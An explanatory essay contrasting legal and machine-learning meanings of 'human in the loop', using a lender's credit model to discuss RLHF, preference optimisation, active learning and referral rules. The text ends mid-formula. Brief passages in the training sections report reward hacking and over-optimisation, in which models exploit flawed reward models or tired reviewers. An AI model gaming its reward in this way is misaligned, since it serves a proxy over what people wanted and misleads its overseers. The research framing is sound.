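# What "human in the loop" means to lawyers and to machine learning engineers

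## What the phrase means and where it came from

A "human in the loop" is a person who takes part in an automated system's learning or decisions. Engineers, lawyers, regulators and software vendors all use the phrase, often to reassure people, but they do not all mean the same person.

If a board member at a consumer lender asks whether a human is in the loop of the statistical model that scores its loan applications, the lender's engineer and lawyer could both honestly say yes but mean different people. The engineer means the underwriters (the staff who judge credit risk) whose judgements the model learned from. Before launch, they labelled several thousand old applications sound or unsound, and for some pairs marked which of the two applicants they would rather have lent to. The lawyer means a loan officer who can open the file of someone the model scored badly this week and change the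 outcome. The underwriters never saw that applicant, and the loan officer may have had no part in building the model. If the lender dismissed the loan officer, the engineer's answer would still be yes, but the lawyer's would be no.

This confusion is familiar. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) begins with a similar pair, an annotator who labels examples for a learning system and a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. Computer scientists call both of them "humans in the loop".

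### From training data to a refused loan

During training, an algorithm compares a model's guesses about past cases with known answers and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the guesses are close enough. In lending, most of the answers come from records of whether borrowers repaid, so nobody has to label them by hand. People supply the answers that the records lack, such as whether a bank statement looks forged. Training-stage feedback is the labels, rankings and corrections that people give while a model is being built or updated. Chatbot developers depend on one form of it, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people preferred in comparisons.

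After training comes the stage engineers call inference, or run time, when the lender uses the model. A new application goes in and an output comes out in a fraction of a second, while the parameters stay the same. A person who examines that output is doing run-time review. The lender may retrain its model every few months, but the training that shaped any one applicant's score was over before the application arrived.

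A system's output can be a score, a recommendation or a decision. Suppose a model puts a loan applicant's chance of default at 12 per cent. That score is a prediction. The lender's software compares it with a cut-off that managers chose, say 10 per cent, and displays "decline". This is a recommendation if an officer still has to act on it. The decision is the lender's refusal of the loan, which settles the applicant's position. Software can carry out all these steps without a pause, and an officer who comes between the recommendation and the decision may only follow the score.

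The EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, lists "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" as kinds of output. Engineers sometimes rely on these distinctions ("our model only scores, people decide"), but they do not always hold in law. In *SCHUFA*, a case about a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, as Baum and Laux point out.

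EU law also has its own names for the parties. Under the AI Act, the provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. This lender is both, because it built its model and runs it. If it had bought the model from a software company, that company would be the provider and the lender only the deployer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, uses different terms. The controller decides why and how to process personal data, and the data subject is the person the data concern. The lender is a controller, and the data subjects include the applicant and the people whose old applications were used to train the model.

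None of these names fits the underwriters who did the labelling. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a guide for organisations that must let a person review automated decisions, also leaves them out. It is written for "designers", who set up the human intervention, and "assessors", who carry it out. The loan officer is an assessor, but the underwriters are neither, because they finished their work before there was any decision to review.

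### What a loop is

The word "loop" comes from control engineering. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on feedback by Karl Åström and Richard Murray, defines feedback as an interaction between two or more systems in which each influences the other. A system is closed loop if these connections form a cycle and open loop if something breaks the cycle. A thermostat is the usual example of a closed loop. A sensor measures the room's temperature, a controller compares it with the temperature the occupant wants and switches the boiler on or off, the room warms or cools, and the sensor measures again. A boiler on a timer is open loop because it runs on the same schedule whatever the room's temperature.

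A human is in such a loop when the cycle runs through a person. A driver without cruise control reads the speedometer, judges the speed, presses the pedal and reads the speedometer again. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the picture to work by Sheridan and colleagues on remotely operated machines. Their diagram of a person monitoring, operating or reprogramming a machine through an extended control circuit may be one of the earliest. Information travels from the sensors to the person, and instructions travel back to the machine.

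Wilson and his co-authors think the picture misleads when people apply it to decision systems, because these have no return path. The lender's model draws on a credit bureau, a bank and an application form. A refusal goes to the applicant and doesn't change what the model reads next from those sources, whereas the boiler changes what the thermostat reads. This is true of a single application but less true of the lender's loans taken together, since repayments come in over the following months and the lender can retrain the model on them. Even then the loop is slow and incomplete, because nobody finds out whether the people the lender refused would have repaid.

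They also distinguish a control loop from an information loop. A colleague who promises to "keep you in the loop" is promising to keep you informed, and normally expects no action in return. A loan officer who receives a daily list of refusals is in the loop in this weaker sense, even if the officer can't change any of them.

Wilson and colleagues think one class of system does contain a real loop, namely interactive machine learning, in which people's feedback repeatedly improves the model. But they add that learning loops "are not designed to provide oversight". If they are right, the lender's engineer uses the word "loop" more accurately, at least when the labelling happens in repeated rounds, but the lawyer's meaning is closer to what most people hope the phrase means.

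### Aviation, weapons and machine learning

The phrase reached AI by several routes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) identifies three traditions of use, each with a different job for the human. In the aviation tradition, the human is expected to prevent unintended harm. In the tradition that runs through autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the human's responses are used for further training.

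The aviation line goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper that takes most of its examples from process plants and some from flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers who automate a process leave the operator to check that the automatic system is running correctly and, when it is not, to take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires practised skill and a sense of what the process is doing at that moment. An operator who only watches loses the skill and never develops that sense.

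Sellen and Horvitz (2023), in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, apply the lesson to AI. They recall China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that plunged 30,000 feet in 1985. Reliance on the autopilot during an engine failure had contributed to the pilot's disorientation. Such a pilot is "out of the loop". When Sellen and Horvitz urge designers to keep humans in the loop, they mean keeping people engaged in the work instead of leaving them to monitor it. Being in the loop in this sense depends on attention and awareness, so a pilot who is authorized to take the controls can still be out of it. The same could be true of a loan officer who has an override button but has not studied a file in months.

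Writers on weapons care more about who gives the command. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, sorts robotic weapons by the human's part in using force. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". A human-on-the-loop weapon acts under the supervision of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input.

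The organisation recognised early that such labels can overstate human control. It counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was very limited, and it quoted Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured autonomous weapons, on the uselessness of an operator who is "merely a rubber stamp". Human Rights Watch (2013) compared its terms with those of the US Defense Department's 2012 directive and found that the department's "autonomous weapon system" also covered weapons under human supervision. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still described a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

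The lender's lawyer uses the phrase in the sense closest to this one, because the lawyer cares about the loan officer's authority over a particular case. The large difference is that a lender can reverse a refusal a week later, so a human who reviews the case afterwards can still correct a mistake, which is seldom possible once a missile has been fired.

For the machine learning meaning, Mitchell and colleagues point to Burr Settles's work on active learning and to a 2014 article on interactive machine learning by Saleema Amershi and others. In active learning, the algorithm selects the examples the model is least certain about and a person labels them, so nobody has to label thousands of easy ones. At the lender, it might select a few hundred old applications that the model can hardly classify and send them to the underwriters. Their labels go into the training data, the engineer retrains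 the model, and the algorithm selects again. This is a cycle in the control engineer's sense, but the underwriter is in it as a source of information and has no authority over anybody's loan, which may have been repaid years ago.

These uses of the phrase now overlap for people who use AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little instruction. The user of an agent watches for harm and approves its actions, and a developer may use those approvals in training. Mitchell and her co-authors therefore define human-in-the-loop broadly, as people taking an active part by "providing feedback, validating output, making decisions, or labeling data". This definition is broad enough that the lender's engineer and its lawyer could both accept it without noticing that they disagree.

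A single act can be both run-time review and training-stage feedback. When the loan officer overturns a refusal and the engineer adds the correction to the next round of training data, the officer's decision changes the applicant's outcome and helps train the model. Labelling an old file can also help train the model, but it does not reopen this week's refusal.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop further, to requirements, design, development, deployment, use, operations and governance. Under that definition, nearly everyone involved with the lender's model would probably be in the loop. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) also sees a place for human judgement during design, in real-time monitoring and in audits after a decision, but cautions that adding a human to the process does not in itself ensure better outcomes.

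### The Expert Group's three definitions

European lawyers often start from ethics guidelines that are not law. An independent group set up by the European Commission published them on 8 April 2019, as *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Ó Fathaigh, 2019) records. The AI Act refers to them in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. The articles themselves use terms other than "human in the loop". Article 14 of the Act requires "human oversight" of high-risk systems, and Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing".

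The group described three approaches to oversight. The wording of the first two below follows the guidelines, as *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces them:

- Human-in-the-loop is "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". The group added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable.
- Human-on-the-loop is "the capability for human intervention during the design cycle of the system", together with monitoring of the system's operation.
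- Human-in-command is the ability to supervise the system's activity as a whole and to decide when and how to use it.

The strongest of these requires only a "capability" to intervene, which is a weak condition. Suppose the lender's software sends out refusals by itself, and the loan officer can stop any of them but doesn't have to look at them. The officer has the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, so the Expert Group's wording puts the officer in the loop. Under the weapons classification, the same officer is only on the loop, because the software acts without a command. Later interpretations tend to be stricter. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a lawyer's commentary on the AI Act published by In Principle, treats human-in-the-loop as a process that cannot finish without a person's conscious, active involvement, and Baum and Laux base their own causal definition on a similar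 requirement.

A human in command oversees the system as a whole rather than decisions about individual applicants. The In Principle commentary gives the example of a system that decides on pay rises, where humans check that the overall results keep to a set level of parity but do not analyse any single decision. The lender's equivalent would be a head of credit who compares refusal rates across groups of applicants each quarter and can withdraw the model.

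The human-on-the-loop definition is the unusual one because it mentions the design cycle. A weapons lawyer would not expect this, because in *Losing Humanity* the human on the loop is an operator watching a machine in action. The commentary leaves out the design cycle and reduces human-on-the-loop to ongoing monitoring. For the lender's engineer, the mention of the design cycle is the most useful phrase in the guidelines, but it helps only to a limited extent. Underwriters who label training examples could plausibly count as people intervening while the system is being designed. However, the group joined design-cycle intervention to monitoring with an "and", so labelling alone meets at most half of the definition, which is for a human *on* the loop rather than in it.

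## Human feedback during training

The lender's underwriters finished labelling before the scoring model handled its first live application. Most people engineers call "humans in the loop" in the training sense do similar work.

In supervised learning, the ordinary way to train a scoring model, every training example needs a label, the answer the model should learn to give. Some labels take no extra work to collect, such as the spam flags that people put on unwanted email, an example Settles (2009) gives in *Active Learning Literature Survey*. Others take a long time to produce. Marking up recorded speech word by word can take ten times as long as the recording, and marking up individual speech sounds can take 400 times as long, or nearly seven hours for one minute of audio.

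A label may record a fact, such as "repaid in full" for a past loan, or an opinion, such as an underwriter's "unsound" for an application. Lenders know about repayment only for the people they lent to. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) addresses this gap with reject inference, a family of techniques that assign labels to refused applications. Its method repeatedly uses a model's predictions as labels and retrains on them, and it did better than earlier strategies on a real credit data set. An underwriter who marks a refused application "sound" also supplies a missing label, and like the model's, it is a guess about a loan that was never made.

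Large language models have not removed the need for people to label data. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 144 specialists in language processing around the turn of 2025. Of the 138 who had at some point run short of labelled data, 94 per cent agreed that this shortage was still a limiting factor, and only 30 per cent thought synthetic data from generative AI was a viable solution for their own tasks. The sample probably leans towards people who care about labelling, since the researchers emailed about 600 people who had published on the subject.

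### Active learning

Active learning helps an engineer spend a limited labelling budget well. In each round, an algorithm ranks a large pool of unlabelled examples by how much labelling each one would probably improve the model. A person, whom Settles calls an "oracle", then labels the top few.

The usual ranking method is uncertainty sampling, which favours the examples the model is least sure how to label. Its simplest form is the least-confidence rule:

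choose the x that maximises 1 − max p(y|x)

Here x is an unlabelled example, y is a possible label, and p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to that label. The maximum is over all labels, so 1 − max p(y|x) is the model's estimate of the chance that its most probable label is wrong.

Suppose the lender is training a model to sort bank statements into genuine, altered and unreadable ones, and three statements remain in the pool.

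| Statement | Genuine | Altered | Unreadable | 1 − max p(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The rule sends statement 3 to an underwriter. A lender might reasonably prefer to ask about statement 2, where the model can hardly tell a genuine document from an altered one. Margin sampling, a variant that picks the example with the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels, would choose statement 2, because its gap is 0.02 and statement 3's is 0.15. With only two labels, both rules pick the example whose label probabilities are nearest to 0.5.

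Suppose a lender uses a model to predict whether applicants will repay or default, and refuses anyone with more than a 10 per cent chance of default. Uncertainty sampling selects applicants with about a 50 per cent chance of default, who are easy refusals for this lender. The close calls are the applicants near 10 per cent. The files most useful for training the model are therefore generally not the ones where a second look could change an applicant's outcome.

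Choosing which examples to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In an artificial example with 400 data points, Settles trained one model on 30 randomly chosen labels and another on 30 labels chosen by uncertainty sampling. The random labels produced a model that classified about 70 per cent of the remaining points correctly, compared with about 90 per cent for uncertainty sampling. The advantage was smaller on a real task, separating messages about baseball from messages about hockey, where accuracy after 30 labels was 73 per cent with random selection and 81 per cent with uncertainty sampling.

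Romberg and colleagues also asked how active learning is used in practice. Among 33 recent projects with human annotators, uncertainty sampling was the most common strategy, and 39 per cent stopped when the money ran out. The wait between batches of questions ranged from under a minute to a week. Users named hard cases, which active learning is designed to select, as their main obstacle.

*From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of newer methods, describes a move towards having language models write new examples for labelling as well as select existing ones. Generating examples is an old idea with a known weakness, which is that people may be unable to label the results. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment in which a learning system generated images of handwritten characters, and many of them contained no symbol that a person could recognise.

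### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Labels suit questions that have a right answer. Suppose the lender also wants a language model to draft the letters that explain refusals. Many letters would be acceptable, and an underwriter may find it hard to write a good example but easy to say which of two drafts is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives this as one reason for training on comparisons.

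RLHF normally starts with a model already trained on human-written demonstrations. The engineer gives it a prompt, here the facts of a refusal, and samples several drafts, which differ because the model's word choice is partly random. A labeller then marks which drafts are better.

These comparisons train the reward model, which is usually a language model whose final layer has been swapped for one that outputs a single number. Write r(A) for the number it gives to draft A. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two such numbers into a prediction of the labeller's choice:

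P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If draft A scores 2.3 and draft B scores 1.3, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer A about 73 times in 100. A gap of 0 gives 0.5 and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Scores of 102.3 and 101.3 would give the same prediction, since only the difference counts. A single reward therefore has no meaning on its own, unlike a 12 per cent chance of default.

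Training adjusts the reward model to make its predictions fit the recorded choices. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

and the engineer averages this over all the comparisons. If the labeller did prefer A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeller preferred B, the gap is −1 and the loss is about 1.31. The surprising choice also pushes the two scores harder, in proportion to 0.73 instead of 0.27. The same formula would fit the underwriters' earlier judgements about which of two past applicants they would rather have lent to, with applicants in place of drafts.

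In the last step the language model drafts letters for new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring drafts become more likely. The aim is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where x is the prompt and y the output, π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to that output, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and a draft with a reward of 2 has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 0.3 and the draft counts for 1.7. Averaged over the model's outputs, the logarithm is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

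The penalty exists because the reward model is imperfect. Without it, Liu and colleagues explain, the language model may drift far from its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. People compared drafts like those the starting model wrote, so the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores very different drafts.

No labeller takes part in the last step, reinforcement learning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For this step OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward came from a model's prediction of what labellers would have preferred. Engineers can repeat the process by collecting new comparisons on the improved model, which would make a loop in the control engineer's sense. But most of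 the InstructGPT comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed how to do without the separate reward model. For any reward r, the objective above has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π* is the best possible model and Z(x) is a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r gives β log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. With the prompt left out of the notation, what remains is

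P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) )

This expression contains only probabilities that the language model supplies, so the engineer can fit it directly to the comparisons. If β = 0.5 and the model has become 2.7 times as likely as the starting model to write A and 1/2.7 times as likely to write B, the gap is 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1, because the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. The predicted preference is again 0.73. The method removes the reward model and the reinforcement learning, but somebody still has to make the comparisons.

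### Who the InstructGPT labellers were

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The researchers chose people partly for agreeing with them about which texts were sensitive and which outputs were better, with a soft cut-off at 75 per cent agreement. Of the 19 contractors who answered a demographic survey, three quarters were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 per cent each, followed by American at 17 per cent.

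The training set for the reward model had 33,207 prompts. For each one, a labeller ranked between four and nine outputs, which produces between 6 and 36 pairs, so the total is between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. That number overstates the human effort, because each ranking produces many closely related pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted (matched its training data too closely) after one pass through the data.

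This small group had a large effect on the model. In evaluations, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred the outputs of a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

### Faults in the signal

The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other on about 73 per cent of comparisons. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of choices by labellers whose judgements had helped train them and 69.6 per cent of choices by labellers left out of the training, so they carried over fairly well to other labellers from the same pool. However, because of cost, only one labeller judged most comparisons, which hid any disagreement about those pairs. The reward model therefore learned a single scale of quality from people whose standards differed. Ouyang and colleagues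 doubted that the average preference was always the right target, for instance when a text mainly affects a minority group. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) raises the same objection by asking "whose human feedback?"

Labellers also reward things nobody asked them to reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the qualities people said they valued in AI responses with the ratings they gave. The ratings were associated at least as strongly with length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not asked about, as with textual measures of the surveyed qualities. People's written comments were more informative, since those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight. An underwriter who sincerely says stable income matters most might similarly be favouring tidy paperwork.

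Labelling instructions can also cause problems. OpenAI told its labellers to reward humility about what can be known, and its researchers suspected that this made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

The more serious weakness is that a reward model can generalise badly to new outputs. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; online version September 2026), Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective" and describes over-optimisation, in which training raises the reward at the expense of what people wanted. If labellers slightly favoured longer refusal letters, the lender's model could learn to write very long ones, and the reward would keep rising as the letters got worse. The drift penalty limits this but does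 not correct the reward model. Direct preference optimisation may have the same problem. The 2023 paper left open how over-optimisation shows up in that method, and suggested that a slight decline in one of its own results might be an instance.

Sometimes developers reuse approvals and corrections from users or reviewers as training data. Mitchell and colleagues worry that when the people giving this feedback are tired, they can become "the exploitable part of the reward channel". A tired user may approve a plan because it reads smoothly, and a system trained on such approvals could come to produce plans that are easy to skim.

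### AI feedback and automatic checks

Developers now have several substitutes for human comparisons. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model judges which output is better. In Constitutional AI, a well-known version of this method, the judging model follows written principles. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the output, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against tests. Rubrics fall between these methods. A language model checks the output against each of several explicit criteria for quality, and the results are combined into a single reward.

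How far models have replaced people depends on the task. According to Lambert, models have largely taken over writing demonstrations, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. Academic studies find that synthetic comparisons perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert gives about $500,000 as the price of a smaller contract with a data vendor. Mitchell and colleagues see an economic shift towards AI feedback, but *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, from June 2026, still describes most providers as heavily dependent on RLHF. It also notes how little they disclose, so any overall percentage would be a guess. The evidence doesn't support the idea that human comparisons have disappeared, however.

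Automatic checks have expanded fastest where answers are easy to verify. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) considers them cheaper and less subjective than rubrics in mathematics and coding, and says the case for rubrics is strongest in tasks that require partial credit or depend on safety or the quality of an explanation. The lender's letters need both kinds of assessment. A program can check that the letter states the right loan amount and the reason recorded on the file. Whether an applicant would understand the explanation is a matter of judgement, which a rubric leaves to another model.

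A model that gives feedback in place of humans can be wrong. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any departure of the AI's preferences from human ones, so human preference remains the standard even when no human labels the data. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for cases where the model checking the criteria during training accepts outputs that a stronger panel of judges rejects. It also warns that a rubric can become easier to exploit as the model being trained adapts to it. Despite its optimistic title, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also says that rubric rewards depend strongly on the quality of the verifier.

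Active learning can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses it to collect preference data with less human annotation, though according to the paper, the method may amplify biases in the prompts, the annotators or the judging models.

People still decide what counts as good in all these methods, but less directly, by writing the principles, the rubric or the tests. Lambert thinks people remain essential for establishing correct answers and for guiding training. At the lender, an underwriter might draft a rubric for refusal letters in one afternoon, and it would then shape thousands of letters that the underwriter never reads.

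### What a labeller can change

A labeller can change how a model treats a whole class of inputs. If the underwriters consistently mark applications with irregular income as unsound, the scoring model will probably give freelancers lower scores for as long as the lender uses it. Those scores may affect more people than a loan officer's decisions do over a career.

The same labeller has no control over what happens to an identified person. Even if an applicant's old file was in the training set, the underwriter gives that person no individual attention when they apply again, because the old label is only one of thousands that shaped the model's parameters.

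OpenAI's labellers could not see where a given output would appear. Early in the project, the researchers asked them to judge whether outputs were "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. The instructions for the final evaluations listed loan applications among the "high stakes" domains where labellers should be less willing to sacrifice truthfulness or harmlessness for helpfulness. Such an instruction can favour models that are more careful about loans in general, but no labeller decided an actual borrower's case.

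Baum and Laux make a related distinction between influencing a decision process and influencing a single decision. They accept that a person can exercise a kind of corrective control in advance, by setting constraints for a system already in service and revising them after seeing how it behaves. They count a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life as design. On that view, an underwriter who labelled old files once took part in design. An underwriter who returns every quarter to study the refusals and relabel examples for the next version has a better claim to be correcting the system, although the legal value of that work is a separate question and the correction comes too late for the people already refused.

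## Review queues, escalation and approval prompts

Once the model has scored an application, the software around it either acts on the score or passes the case to a person.

Suppose the lender receives three applications. The model puts the first applicant's chance of default at 4 per cent, and the software approves the loan within seconds. It refuses the second applicant, at 60 per cent, just as fast. Both decisions are automatic releases, meaning that they reach the applicant without anyone opening the file. The third applicant, at 12 per cent, goes into the review queue, the list of cases that the software sends to people for a decision. A loan officer reads the application and the bank statements alongside the score, then approves, refuses or escalates the case to a senior officer. Escalation often follows fixed rules. The lender might require it for any loan above €50,000, or whenever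 an officer suspects a forged document, whatever the model's score.

All three cases should leave a log entry with the score, the model version, the thresholds in force that day and the outcome. The entry should also show whether software or a named person decided, because an auditor could not otherwise tell a reviewed approval from an automatic one. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes a log that records whether each approval came from a user or a setting.

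### Chow's reject rule

Somebody has to choose which scores lead to the queue. The classic method is Chow's reject rule, from 1970, which refers a case when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of referral. If every error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and a referral costs c, the rule is

refer x when 1 − max p(y|x) > c

The left-hand side is the same quantity that the least-confidence rule of active learning uses to pick old files for labelling. Here it determines whether a person sees a live case.

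*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the rule for two labels and c = 0.2. The software gives an answer when the model assigns either label a probability above 80 per cent, and refers every other case. It treats 88 and 96 per cent the same, because both are above the threshold. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) points out that with two labels, c also has to be below 0.5. A coin toss is wrong half the time, so if c were higher, even guessing would be better than referring the case.

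Suppose a default costs the lender €4,500 and turning away a good customer costs it €500. At a 10 per cent chance of default, approval and refusal each have an expected cost of €450, which is why managers put the cut-off there. For the applicant at 12 per cent, approval has an expected cost of 0.12 × €4,500 = €540 and refusal 0.88 × €500 = €440, so software working alone would refuse. If a referral costs €405, it is cheaper than either, and the case goes to the queue. At that price, every applicant with a chance of default between 9 and 19 per cent is referred. If a referral costs €270, the range widens to between 6 and 46 per cent.

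The €405 price of a referral has to cover more than ten minutes of a loan officer's time. If that time cost €10 and were the whole price, the rule would refer every applicant scored between about 0.2 and 98 per cent, which is nearly everybody. Officers make mistakes too, because they can't know whether a borrower will repay. The price should therefore include the expected cost of their errors and of the delay that each extra case causes for the others in the queue.

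Chow's rule also depends on the model's probabilities being accurate. Hendrickx and colleagues consider the rule inappropriate when the probabilities are estimated from data, as a lender's always are, and prefer to set the threshold from the model's measured error rates. If applicants given an 8 per cent chance of default actually default 13 per cent of the time, the software will approve people whom the rule was meant to refer.

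A model can also be confident about an application unlike any in its training data, such as one from a seafarer paid in three currencies. The survey separates ambiguity rejection, for cases where the evidence supports either outcome, from novelty rejection, for cases unlike the training examples. Common classifiers such as logistic regression and decision trees learn how an applicant's details relate to repayment but not how unusual those details are. A confidence threshold alone may therefore miss the seafarer's application, so the lender needs a separate detector for unusual cases.

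### Coverage, error and the lender's queue

Few lenders could reliably estimate the cost of a referral, but they know how many staff they have, so an engineer can rank applications by the model's confidence and refer a fixed share to them, starting with the least certain. This is a form of selective prediction, in which engineers evaluate a system by its coverage (the share of cases the model decides) and its error rate on those cases. Referring more cases lowers coverage and normally the error rate too.

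Suppose the lender's model would get 800 of a day's 10,000 applications wrong if it decided them all. The 500 least certain decisions include 150 of those errors, and the 2,000 least certain include 450. Ten reviewers working eight hours each have 4,800 minutes in total.

| Share referred | Cases in the queue | Minutes per case | Cases nobody sees | Model's errors among unseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
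| 5% | 500 | 9.6 | 9,500 | 650 (6.8%) |
| 20% | 2,000 | 2.4 | 8,000 | 350 (4.4%) |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |

These times leave nothing for breaks or escalations. To keep 9.6 minutes a case at 20 per cent, the lender would need 40 reviewers.

Reviewing 20 per cent of cases instead of 5 per cent puts 300 more errors in front of reviewers, but whether applicants gain depends on what a reviewer can do in 2.4 minutes. Suppose that with 9.6 minutes per case, reviewers correct all 150 errors in their queue and add none, so the day ends with 650 wrong decisions. At 20 per cent, 350 errors still go unreviewed, so reviewers have to correct at least 150 of the 450 in their queue to match that result. If hurried reviewers also wrongly overturn one in ten of the 1,550 cases in the queue that the model got right, they have to correct 305 of the 450 errors to break even.

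Reviewers' skill has no effect on the cases outside the queue. If the lender refers 5 per cent of its 10,000 daily applications, the other 9,500 applicants get an outcome that nobody has looked at, which matters in law as well as in statistics. The lender can't count the errors among them properly, because the people it refused leave no repayment record.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to sending a case to the reviewer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel's *Predict Responsibly* (2017) proposed learning to defer, in which the software also learns where the human is reliable. The model can answer yes, answer no or pass the case to the human. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a model that is poor at detecting a type of melanoma without pigment. An ordinary reject rule would send those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, it may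 be better for the model to answer despite its uncertainty.

The loss for each case in their method is

(1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (human's loss)

where s is 1 if the model passes and 0 if it answers. If the human's loss is the same for every case, it becomes a constant, and what remains is the ordinary reject rule. Madras and colleagues therefore describe that rule as a special case of learning to defer. It fits a reviewer who is equally good at everything, which few loan officers are.

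Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule when all errors cost the same and asking is free:

refer x when max p(y|x) ≤ P(the human is right | x)

This rule can give the opposite answer to Chow's. If c = 0.2, the model is 90 per cent sure and an officer would be right 95 per cent of the time, Chow's rule lets the model decide, but this rule refers the case to the officer. If the model is 60 per cent sure and the officer would be right 55 per cent of the time, Chow's rule refers the case, but this rule lets the model decide.

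Mozannar and Sontag also train the model and the referral rule together. If the lender's officers judge freelancers well, perhaps because they can ring a client and ask about unpaid invoices, training can fit a simple model mainly to salaried applicants instead of fitting it badly to both groups.

Madras and colleagues argue that if human decision-makers are biased against a group, a less biased model should refer fewer of that group's cases to them. In their simulations, deferring to people improved accuracy, fairness or both, even when the reviewers were biased or inconsistent. A lender that followed this advice would give the least human review to the applicants its officers treat worst. That may well reduce wrongful refusals, but it is an odd result for anyone who thinks of human review as a protection.

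The simulations used partly synthetic data because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate. The lender would have the same trouble evaluating its decisions about the people it refused.

### Queues that fill up

Most of this research does not account for staffing. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), it typically assumes one model and one human, with a referral rule learned in advance from stored data. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets the reviewer's performance vary with the work already done that session, and sets upper and lower limits on workload.

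Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, put the queue itself into the rule. In their set-up a language model answers questions and attaches a confidence level to each answer, based for example on how often several attempts agree. The system refers a question when

cost of an error × (1 − accuracy at that confidence level) > M(b)

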